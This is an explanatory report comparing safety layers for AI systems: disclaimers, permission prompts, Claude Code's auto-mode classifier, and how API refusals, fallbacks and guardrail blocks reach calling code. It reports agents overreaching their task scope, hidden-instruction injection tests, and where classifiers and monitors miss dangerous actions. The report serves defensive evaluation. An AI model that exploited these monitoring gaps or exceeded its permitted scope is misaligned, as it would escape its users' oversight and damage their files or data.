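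More generally, let *c* be the share of bad answers that the layer flags, *h* the heed rate, and *u* the share of unflagged bad answers that people catch themselves. People then catch *ch* + (1 − *c*)*u* of the bad answers, and the layer helps only if this is more than they would have caught without it. A layer that flags 90% of bad answers would help the bank even if employees heeded only 50% of the flags and caught no unflagged errors, because they would still catch 45 of the 100. If the layer flags 30% and the heed rate is 80%, the bank benefits only if employees still catch at least 23% of the unflagged errors.

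When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", people could see that a headline without a stamp was unchecked, and the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. A safety layer could give every answer a status, such as "checked against the rate sheet" or "not checked". But the "checked" status would raise trust in whatever the layer missed, so it needs to specify what was checked. A reply that passed a search for card numbers can still contain the wrong interest rate.

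Labels that describe where content came from have similar side effects. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims that came with those images, but also made people more receptive to false claims with unlabelled photographs and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people rated the same text as less accurate when it had an AI label. If a label doesn't indicate whether a particular claim is wrong, people apply their doubts to all labelled content.

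### Warnings on AI answers

Most chatbots display a general disclaimer, such as a line under the text box saying that AI can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that users may come to ignore this line because it appears whatever the topic or risk. They may even take it as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that compared three ways to make people more careful with AI advice. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, with advice from an AI model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, and others saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of. A third group got advice that implied the answer without stating it, so they had to work out the last step themselves. The paper reports that the warnings changed people's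 awareness more than their behaviour, and that having to work out the last step made people rely less on advice in general without helping them tell good advice from bad.

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes a test of the same three methods and is more favorable to disclaimers, reporting that a simple, permanent one can be effective. Highlighting and withheld answers reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice), but they often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their choice of which advice to accept.

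Relying less on AI can make people less accurate. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone would get half right. Someone who accepts every answer scores 70. If a disclaimer makes that person reject 20 answers at random, they lose 14 correct answers, get about 10 of the 20 right themselves, and score 66. If a warning instead makes them reject 20 answers of which 15 are wrong, they lose only 5 correct answers, again get about 10 right themselves, and score 75. A general disclaimer can't show which answers are likely to be wrong because it is the same for every answer.

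Wording can help when it conveys doubt about a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. *PaperTrail* also cites a laboratory study in which highlighting based on the model's confidence helped people catch errors. Both methods depend on the model being less sure when it is wrong, so highlighting can't expose an error that the model makes confidently.

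Both papers describe a controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources, which give people something to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI models add warnings to medical answers much less often than they used to. In 2025, Sonali Sharma and colleagues put the same medical questions and images to models released over several years. The share of answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models on written questions, and from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models on medical images.

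Other studies have found far higher rates, so the rate depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a disclaimer. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in none of the answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which used children's hip X-rays, the older GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers.

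It is unclear how much protection patients have lost. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) cites one study in which disclaimers had minimal effect and another in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Disclaimers may also be missing where they matter most. For DeepSeek R1, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) found almost no linear relationship between how often answers about ten eye emergencies contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

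Referrals seem more promising. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, models almost always explicitly told users to seek care when the questions were most urgent. A person with sudden loss of vision can act on an instruction to go to an emergency department now, whereas a reminder that AI is not a doctor leaves them to decide what to do.

### What makes a warning work

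There is strong evidence that warnings work better when they interrupt people before they act. In one study that Akhawe and Felt review, eye-tracking showed that none of 16 people browsing normally looked at the lock icon that marks a secure connection. In another, Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people realistic phishing emails. The fake site fooled 90% of those whose browser showed a warning without interrupting them. When the browser stopped people before the page opened, the site fooled 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's warning and none of those who saw Firefox's. Meta similarly warns people who are about to share a post that fact-checkers have rated false. Maldita.es reports that at least 53% of European users then decide not to share it, though some might have changed their minds anyway.

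Rare warnings also get more attention. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18% of warnings, and users took longer to decide and clicked through 57% of the time. Expired certificates may also have surprised people because the sites had worked before.

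The evidence that warnings should be specific is weaker. Chrome showed the type of error in the main warning, and people responded differently to different errors. Firefox showed the same information in a second window, and it made little difference. On Twitter, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels in general did not change how people interacted with posts, but labels that explained the problem could. When Google made its warning text plainer, almost nothing changed until it changed the layout too. Specific wording probably helps only if people see it at the right moment and can act on it. Few will look for an explanation, since Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

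Google's blue button shows the value of an easy, safe alternative. For an employee at the online shop, the equivalent might be a warning that appears when they press "send", points out the card number in the reply, and offers a prominent button to remove it. Turning back from a website is easy, but someone who doubts a chatbot's legal advice may have no lawyer to ask. Most people in that position will probably ignore a warning, however well the designer words it.

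## Is it safer to ask a user for approval or to block automatically?

Coding agents allow an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. These AI systems write software and run commands on the user's computer, where one bad command can delete files or leak passwords. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve most commands. Anthropic tested people and a classifier on the same dangerous commands, then made the classifier the default reviewer for individual and team plans in August 2026.

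### The prompt and the classifier

Under the older design, now called Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval before most file edits, commands and network requests. No software judges the action first, so the prompt, unlike a browser's certificate warning, doesn't mean that anything looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the newer design, auto mode. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which settle some actions. It then allows most actions that only read files or that edit files inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that blocks actions such as mass deletions or sending secrets to outsiders. The user gets a notice of each block and can often approve the action afterwards. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for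 approval. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, sometimes without the usual notice.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

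The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked it 937 times (89%).

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so their review helped least with the commands that the classifier missed.

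People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation that Vance and colleagues found with app permissions. Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose when to swap the prompt, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

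Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. People are probably more careful at work, just as participants in the browser experiments were more careful when they used their own bank passwords. But even if working on their own code tripled the testers' catch rate to 41%, the classifier would still catch more than twice as many dangerous commands. More importantly, Anthropic reported results only for dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

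The study also compared blocking with a routine approval prompt, not with a specific warning. A safety layer could run the classifier first and ask the user only about the commands it flagged. If people heeded those flags as often as they heed browser warnings about malware and phishing (77% to 93% of the time), this design would stop 69% to 83% of the dangerous commands, slightly fewer than blocking but far more than routine prompts.

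Two smaller studies suggest that people can do much better than 13.6%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The file contains the raw invoices, but a conventional prompt doesn't show this. Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with conventional prompts and 24.2% when the prompt repeated the user's instructions and explained what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. They took a median of 33 seconds to answer the more detailed prompts, compared with 16 seconds for the conventional ones.

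In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people with no software background who supervised an agent doing everyday tasks such as email and travel. Those asked to approve each action through plain-language prompts blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. But there were only 18 prompts, and seven were for such actions. In both studies, bad requests were common enough to keep people suspicious, unlike in ordinary programming.

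### How users escape the prompts

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI has a similar automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The testers' low catch rate is much better evidence that people don't read the prompts.

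Many users also set their tools to skip approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any command that calls an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python".

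Convenience seems to explain much of users' reliance on automatic approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31.

Developers who are careful in other ways don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't.

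Any comparison of prompts with a classifier must therefore include people who have switched the prompts off. Auto mode reduces this risk by setting aside the broadest allow-rules, so the commands those rules would have let through go to the classifier.

### The classifier's mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons through it before deciding.

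Both stages of the classifier receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to win approval and keeps hidden instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier. But if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may not have enough information to identify the job's owner.

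| Anthropic's test, March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

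Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these error rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. A person who received these as warnings might soon stop reading them. When the classifier blocks instead, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so most mistakes lead to a retry without interrupting anyone. This is a strong argument for automatic blocking, provided that the agent doesn't work around the block.

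Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The later study suggests that few people review every action carefully.

### What happens in real use

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

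This is weaker evidence than the study, because users chose their own mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The way sessions were flagged could also distort the result. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm.

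### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

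*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same requests.

| Product | Overreaching actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

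None of the three blocked overreaching actions significantly more often than permitted ones. However, 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. A user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without adding that colleagues' files are off limits. A classifier can't reliably enforce a rule it hasn't been given. The user knows the rule, so asking for approval could in principle work better, but neither group of researchers tested people on these tasks.

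Sometimes neither a person nor a classifier can judge a command from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. When the harm lay in code that the command ran, each of six existing systems allowed harm in at least 35.3% of test tasks. These included auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier. The researchers' own system, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and checks what changed, reduced the rate to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

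The evidence on deliberate attacks is more favourable to Anthropic. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the newest models ran without the classifier, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval doesn't work but pointed out that the classifier had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any classifier could catch a malicious package if a project's instructions presented installing it as a routine step in running the tests.

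### Asking less often, about larger decisions

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the task and proposes a plan, which the user must approve before the agent edits the code. People evidently exercise judgement when the question is large enough to be worth their time.

The two questions differ in several ways, though. Rejecting a plan is often a normal step in improving it, and the button for doing so reads "No, keep planning". Plans also give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative option.

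Asking users for approval less often may not by itself make them more careful. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight routine actions automatically, so people saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. However, even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

What the agent asks about probably matters more. Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request, such as permission to delete only files belonging to a named person and a named part of the project. Claude Code's classifier then judged the same actions again, and its misses fell from 67% to 8% and its mistaken blocks from 42% to 2%. The three agents also repeated the tasks with these statements, and none proposed an overreaching action. Asking one question about scope at the start could therefore help more than dozens of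 prompts later.

The researchers took these statements from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would write less complete ones. People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. Yan let a third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. A question about the current task, such as whose files the agent may delete, might be easier to answer than a general one about deletion. Developers seem willing to answer such questions, since 57% of those surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

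## Does the software that calls a model notice a flag?

If a programmer writes a check for a warning, the calling code will run it on every request, with none of the alarm fatigue that leads people to ignore repeated warnings. Without a check, the code misses every warning. Much therefore depends on how the provider reports an intervention, because programmers check for some signals out of habit but have to seek out others.

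### A refusal that looks like a success

Web software answers every request with a status number. A 200 means the request succeeded, numbers in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and numbers in the 500s mean the server failed. When a safety classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic returns a 200 with an empty list as the content, and the `stop_reason` field contains "refusal" instead of the usual "end_turn".

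Suppose the online shop uses Fable to summarise bug reports about its website. One report explains how a customer got into someone else's account, and the classifier mistakes it for an attempted attack. This Python program checks only for HTTP errors:

```python
reply = requests.post(URL, headers=HEADERS, json=request)
reply.raise_for_status()        # stops here if the status is 400 or above

data = reply.json()
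summary = "".join(b["text"] for b in data["content"] if b["type"] == "text")
save_summary(report_id, summary)
```

The status is 200, so the program carries on. It joins zero pieces of text and saves an empty summary. The shop's monitoring shows no error, and staff may assume the report had nothing in it, although it was probably the most urgent one of the day.

The corrected version replaces the last line:

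```python
if data["stop_reason"] == "end_turn":
    save_summary(report_id, summary)
elif data["stop_reason"] == "refusal":
    details = data.get("stop_details") or {}
    ask_a_person(report_id, details.get("category"))
else:
    ask_a_person(report_id, data["stop_reason"])
```

Checking only whether the summary is empty would be simpler but would miss some refusals, because a classifier can stop Fable partway through an answer, leaving incomplete text. Anthropic advises developers to discard this text. The final `else` catches answers that ended early for other reasons, such as a length limit, including any reasons Anthropic adds later.

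The same problem occurs when a developer submits many requests as a batch. Anthropic marks a refused item in the results as "succeeded", so a program that counts failures will miss it. Ignoring refusals can also cost money. In June 2026 Anthropic did not charge for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for such refusals in three of its five categories (biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning), where it says false positives are rare. The shop's refusal was about cybersecurity, so it would still be free.

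Researchers can make the same mistake when they test models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the institute's testing tool, handles refusals. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. If a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks and a classifier blocks 20 of the 100 at random, the model scores about 64.

### Reading a fallback

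A developer can avoid many empty answers by adding a `fallbacks` setting to each request, so that another model answers when a classifier stops Fable. Developers originally had to name the other model, but they can now let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. For some categories Anthropic recommends no model, and the refusal stands.

If the shop adds this setting and Opus 4.8 summarises the bug report, the reply shows the switch in three places. The `model` field names Opus instead of Fable. The content starts with a fallback block that names the model that refused, the model that took over and, in the current version, the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` record lists every attempt. Fable's attempt has the type "message" and no output, and Opus's has the type "fallback_message".

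The corrected program detects none of the three. Opus finished its answer, so `stop_reason` is "end_turn", and the program collects only blocks of text. It saves the summary as if Fable had written it. That may not matter for a bug report, but it would spoil a comparison of the two models. Anthropic's launch guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), warns that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

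Later turns in a conversation carry less information. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic usually sends further requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. Suppose an employee discusses the bug report in the shop's internal chat tool, then asks for a polite email to the customer.

| Part of the reply | Question about the bug | Request for the email |
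|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | "end_turn" | "end_turn" |
| `model` | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fallback block | Names both models and the category | None |
| `usage.iterations` | Fable's refusal, then the answer from Opus | Only the answer from Opus |

The second reply has no fallback block because no model refused the request. If the chat tool shows a notice only when it finds a block, the notice appears only once, and the employee may well conclude that Fable is answering again. In June this direct routing applied only to replies sent all at once. It now also applies to streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, so more turns can lack a block.

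A more reliable check uses the record of attempts:

```python
def fallback_model(data):
    if data["stop_reason"] == "refusal":
        return None             # no model answered
    attempts = data["usage"].get("iterations") or []
    types = {a["type"] for a in attempts}
    return data["model"] if "fallback_message" in types else None
```

The function looks for a refusal first because, when every model refuses, the last refusal also appears in the record as a "fallback_message".

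Programs that use fallback still need to handle refusals. Bricken and colleagues point out that fallback has to be set on every request, and that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests without it. If the fallback model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal. Anthropic suggests counting both refusals and answers from fallback models, with an alert for the gap between them.

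Developers also have to keep up with changes in how fallbacks are reported. The launch guide called a retry at the start of a streamed reply "invisible", but Anthropic's current documentation says the reply begins with a fallback block. UK AISI's page says a successful fallback doesn't report the category of the refusal, although Anthropic's format now includes it. Code written from an older description may keep running but fail to detect what it was written to detect.

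The fallbacks that Anthropic calls visible are visible to the calling code, but the format doesn't make the shop's chat tool show the employee a notice like the one in Anthropic's own apps.

### How other providers report an intervention

When Google blocks a model's answer, the software that called the model may receive either an ordinary reply or an error, depending on the interface. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the older format, in which the reply arrives with its content removed and the finish reason "SAFETY". In the newer Interactions API, the request fails with a 400 error and the code "safety", according to Google's *Safety settings*. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that the older interface still works.

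However, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google relies on the models' own safety training and on fixed protections against harms such as child abuse material. When a filter is off, Google Cloud returns no safety scores, so the calling code gets neither a block nor a flag.

Amazon's Bedrock service applies a guardrail only if the developer asks for one. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, when the guardrail blocks something, the stop reason becomes "guardrail_intervened" and the developer's prepared message appears in the field that normally holds the model's answer. This is probably the easiest kind of block to overlook, because a check for missing text would catch an empty summary but not a polite sentence.

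Software that passes on a model's response can make a flag harder to notice. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* shows what a business product returns after a Bedrock block. The content is "Blocked due to policy violation." The `warnings` list is empty, so a programmer who reasonably looked there would find no sign of the block. The details are in a separate object called `guardrail_info`.

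Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains that Microsoft's Azure service filters both prompts and answers by default, at a medium severity threshold. A blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, but a blocked answer returns a 200 status with the finish reason "content_filter". A developer who tests only forbidden prompts could wrongly conclude that every block raises an error. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers need the company's approval to have Azure report harmful content without blocking it.

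Developers notice errors at least sometimes. In *Azure OpenAI API*, dw-eastwind (2026) describes testing a system that prepares quotes for industrial safety equipment. A routine product search triggered a 400 error from the content filter, and the developer asked on a forum how to handle it. If Azure had returned an empty list of products instead, the developer might have looked for the fault in the catalogue.

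OpenAI annotates some harms and returns errors for others. Developers can request moderation scores with an answer, but the scores don't block anything, and OpenAI tells developers to review them before showing the answer to a user. In a streamed reply, the scores arrive after the whole answer, so an application that displays text as it arrives gets them after it has shown the user the answer. A gateway called agentgateway offers a separate check that blocks flagged requests with a 403 error.

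OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for agents misreading their instructions in risky situations, such as transfers of sensitive data. Its response depends on how the developer connects. For some requests to the Responses API, it can stop the conversation and return a 403 error. For others, it can only send an alert, if the developer has set up a way to receive one. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions API. The monitor works in the background, so an agent may have already deleted files before the error arrives.

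| Service | Default | What the calling code receives after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Blocks | A 200 with the stop reason "refusal" |
| Google, Interactions API | Adjustable filters off, core protections on | A 400 error |
| Google, older format | Adjustable filters off, core protections on | An ordinary reply with no content |
| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail unless requested | An ordinary reply with a prepared message |
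| Azure, blocked prompt | Blocks | A 400 error |
| Azure, blocked answer | Blocks | A 200 with the finish reason "content_filter" |
| OpenAI, moderation scores | Off; annotates on request | Nothing, because it never blocks |
| OpenAI, agent monitoring | Blocks, alerts or does nothing, depending on the connection | A 403 error |

A program that uses several of these services needs different code for each. It also has to distinguish a clean result from a check that never ran. OpenAI's moderation field can contain an error instead of scores. Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrail library that by default lets the request continue when a check crashes. The result then has `execution_failed` set to true and `enforcement_triggered` set to false. A program that reads only the second value will treat the crashed check as a pass.

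### A gateway that forwards text unmasked

Sometimes a safety layer detects sensitive text that it is configured to mask, but sends it on unmasked. API7's *PII Detection and Redaction* describes how this happens in the AISIX gateway. A company can configure the gateway to mask personal data, so that the model's provider receives [EMAIL_REDACTED] instead of a customer's email address. But on some routes, such as passthrough routes, which relay requests in the provider's own format, the gateway can read the text but can't write the masked version back. It then forwards the address unmasked and records `mask_unsupported` in its usage log.

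If the shop runs one program on the standard chat route and another on a passthrough route, the masking rule protects only the first program's customers. Both programs get normal answers, so only someone who reads the usage log can discover the difference.

According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the AISIX gateway blocks a request if it can't apply the mask from a company's Presidio or Lakera guardrail. Its built-in guardrail refuses text that it can't read, unless the company has set it to fail open. So by default, the built-in guardrail forwards text in which it has found personal data, even though it refuses unreadable text that only might contain some.

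One argument for forwarding requests when masking fails is that a company that chooses masking over blocking wants requests to continue, and blocking every failed mask could stop an application from working. Anthropic also signs the blocks that contain a model's reasoning, and changing them would make the signature invalid, so AISIX forwards them unchanged whichever guardrail the company uses. But a company that chose masking presumably also wanted the data hidden, and it may not know that some routes can't hide the data and let the request continue.

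API7 recommends blocking when the text must not leave the company. A company can also look for masking failures in advance by using the monitor mode described in API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*. In this mode, the gateway changes nothing but logs what it would have done, including `would_mask_unsupported` where a mask would have failed. This doesn't help with uploaded files, which the gateway never checks. If a file contains customers' email addresses, the log won't show that they went unmasked.

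### How often programs mishandle errors

Ordinary software has a long record of ignoring error signals. In *EIO: Error Handling is Occasionally Correct*, Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues (2008) analysed how Linux file systems and storage drivers pass on error codes. These codes resemble Anthropic's `stop_reason`, since each is a value that the calling code has to check. The code dropped the error in 1,153 places, or 13% of the calls they examined. Many of these cases looked deliberate.

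Mishandled error signals can cause severe failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error, and the code meant to handle it did so incorrectly.

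Yuan and colleagues started from failures and worked backwards, so their sample leaves out errors that programs handled well, and the 92% figure doesn't measure how often programs ignore errors. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error signal or only logged it. In another 8%, the code caught far too broad a range of errors and shut the system down, and in 2% the handler contained little more than a note to finish it later. In 57%, the handler tried to deal with the error and got it wrong.

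Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented 58% of the catastrophic failures. In nine systems, a tool they wrote to search for the most basic mistakes found 143 bugs and bad practices that the developers confirmed or fixed. The online shop could run a similar test by giving its program a saved refusal and checking that no empty summary reaches the database.

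Applications built on language models also seem to have many defects. Yuchen Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications and found more than three types of integration defect in 77% of them. The study can't show how often programs miss a refusal, because the defects ranged well beyond error handling and the study predates Fable. The older studies give better reason to expect that many programs miss refusals.

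### Making a signal harder to ignore

Returning an error status is the simplest remedy. Most programs already have code to handle a failed request, and many client libraries turn an error status into an exception, which interrupts the program unless its code catches it. If the programmer forgets to handle refusals, the program then crashes instead of producing an empty summary.

Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing models, has an option called `fail_on_refusal`, which is off by default. When it is on, a refusal raises an exception and the task fails with an error that names the refusal's category. The first refusal then ends the whole test, unless researchers set Inspect to record the failure and continue.

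But a programmer can catch an exception and throw it away:

```python
try:
    summary = summarise(report)
except Exception:
    summary = ""
```

This code catches every ordinary error, including a refusal, so the summary is empty again. UK AISI warns that when an agent's own code catches exceptions this broadly, it "will swallow" the refusal. To keep errors from being ignored, Java requires programmers either to catch certain exceptions or to declare that a function may raise them. Some programmers write an empty handler, which compiles but does nothing about the error.

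Other languages put success and failure into a single value that the program has to unpack. In Rust, a function can return a `Result`, which contains either an answer or an error:

```rust
match summarise(&report) {
    Ok(summary) => save_summary(id, summary),
    Err(refusal) => ask_a_person(id, refusal.category),
}
```

The compiler won't let the program use the `Result` as if it were text, and it rejects a `match` that leaves out one of the two cases. Programmers can still avoid handling both cases by calling `unwrap`, which extracts the answer or stops the program if there is an error.

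That shortcut contributed to a large outage at Cloudflare on November 18, 2025. A file used to detect bots grew beyond its size limit, the check returned an error, and `unwrap` crashed the software that handled customers' traffic. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. Its older software did not crash on the same file, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away real people. The crash did more damage but was obvious, whereas a website owner could have mistaken the wrong scores for a surge in bots.

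Compilers can also warn when a program ignores a result. C++ has a `nodiscard` attribute for this purpose, and Rust warns about an unused `Result` automatically. These warnings would not have helped the online shop, because its program uses Anthropic's reply and ignores only one field, which a compiler cannot identify as important. Result types have the same weakness. If the library's author treats every 200 response as a success, a refusal arrives inside `Ok` and the compiler gives no warning.

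### Why a provider might still return a 200

In a streamed reply, the server sends the status before the text. If a classifier stops the model halfway through, the server has already sent a 200 and can't change it. Providers that report the stop as an error then have to put the error inside the stream. Google sends a special error event, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that errors may arrive among other streaming events. A program that checks only the status will miss these errors, just as it misses Anthropic's refusals.

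Reporting a refusal as an error can also trigger the wrong response. Many programs automatically retry after a server error, but the same model will usually refuse the request again. A status in the 400s avoids most automatic retries, though a handful of refusals could still set off an outage alarm. If the provider returns a 200 instead, it can include partial text and usage data in the normal format, and one refused item doesn't make a whole batch look broken.

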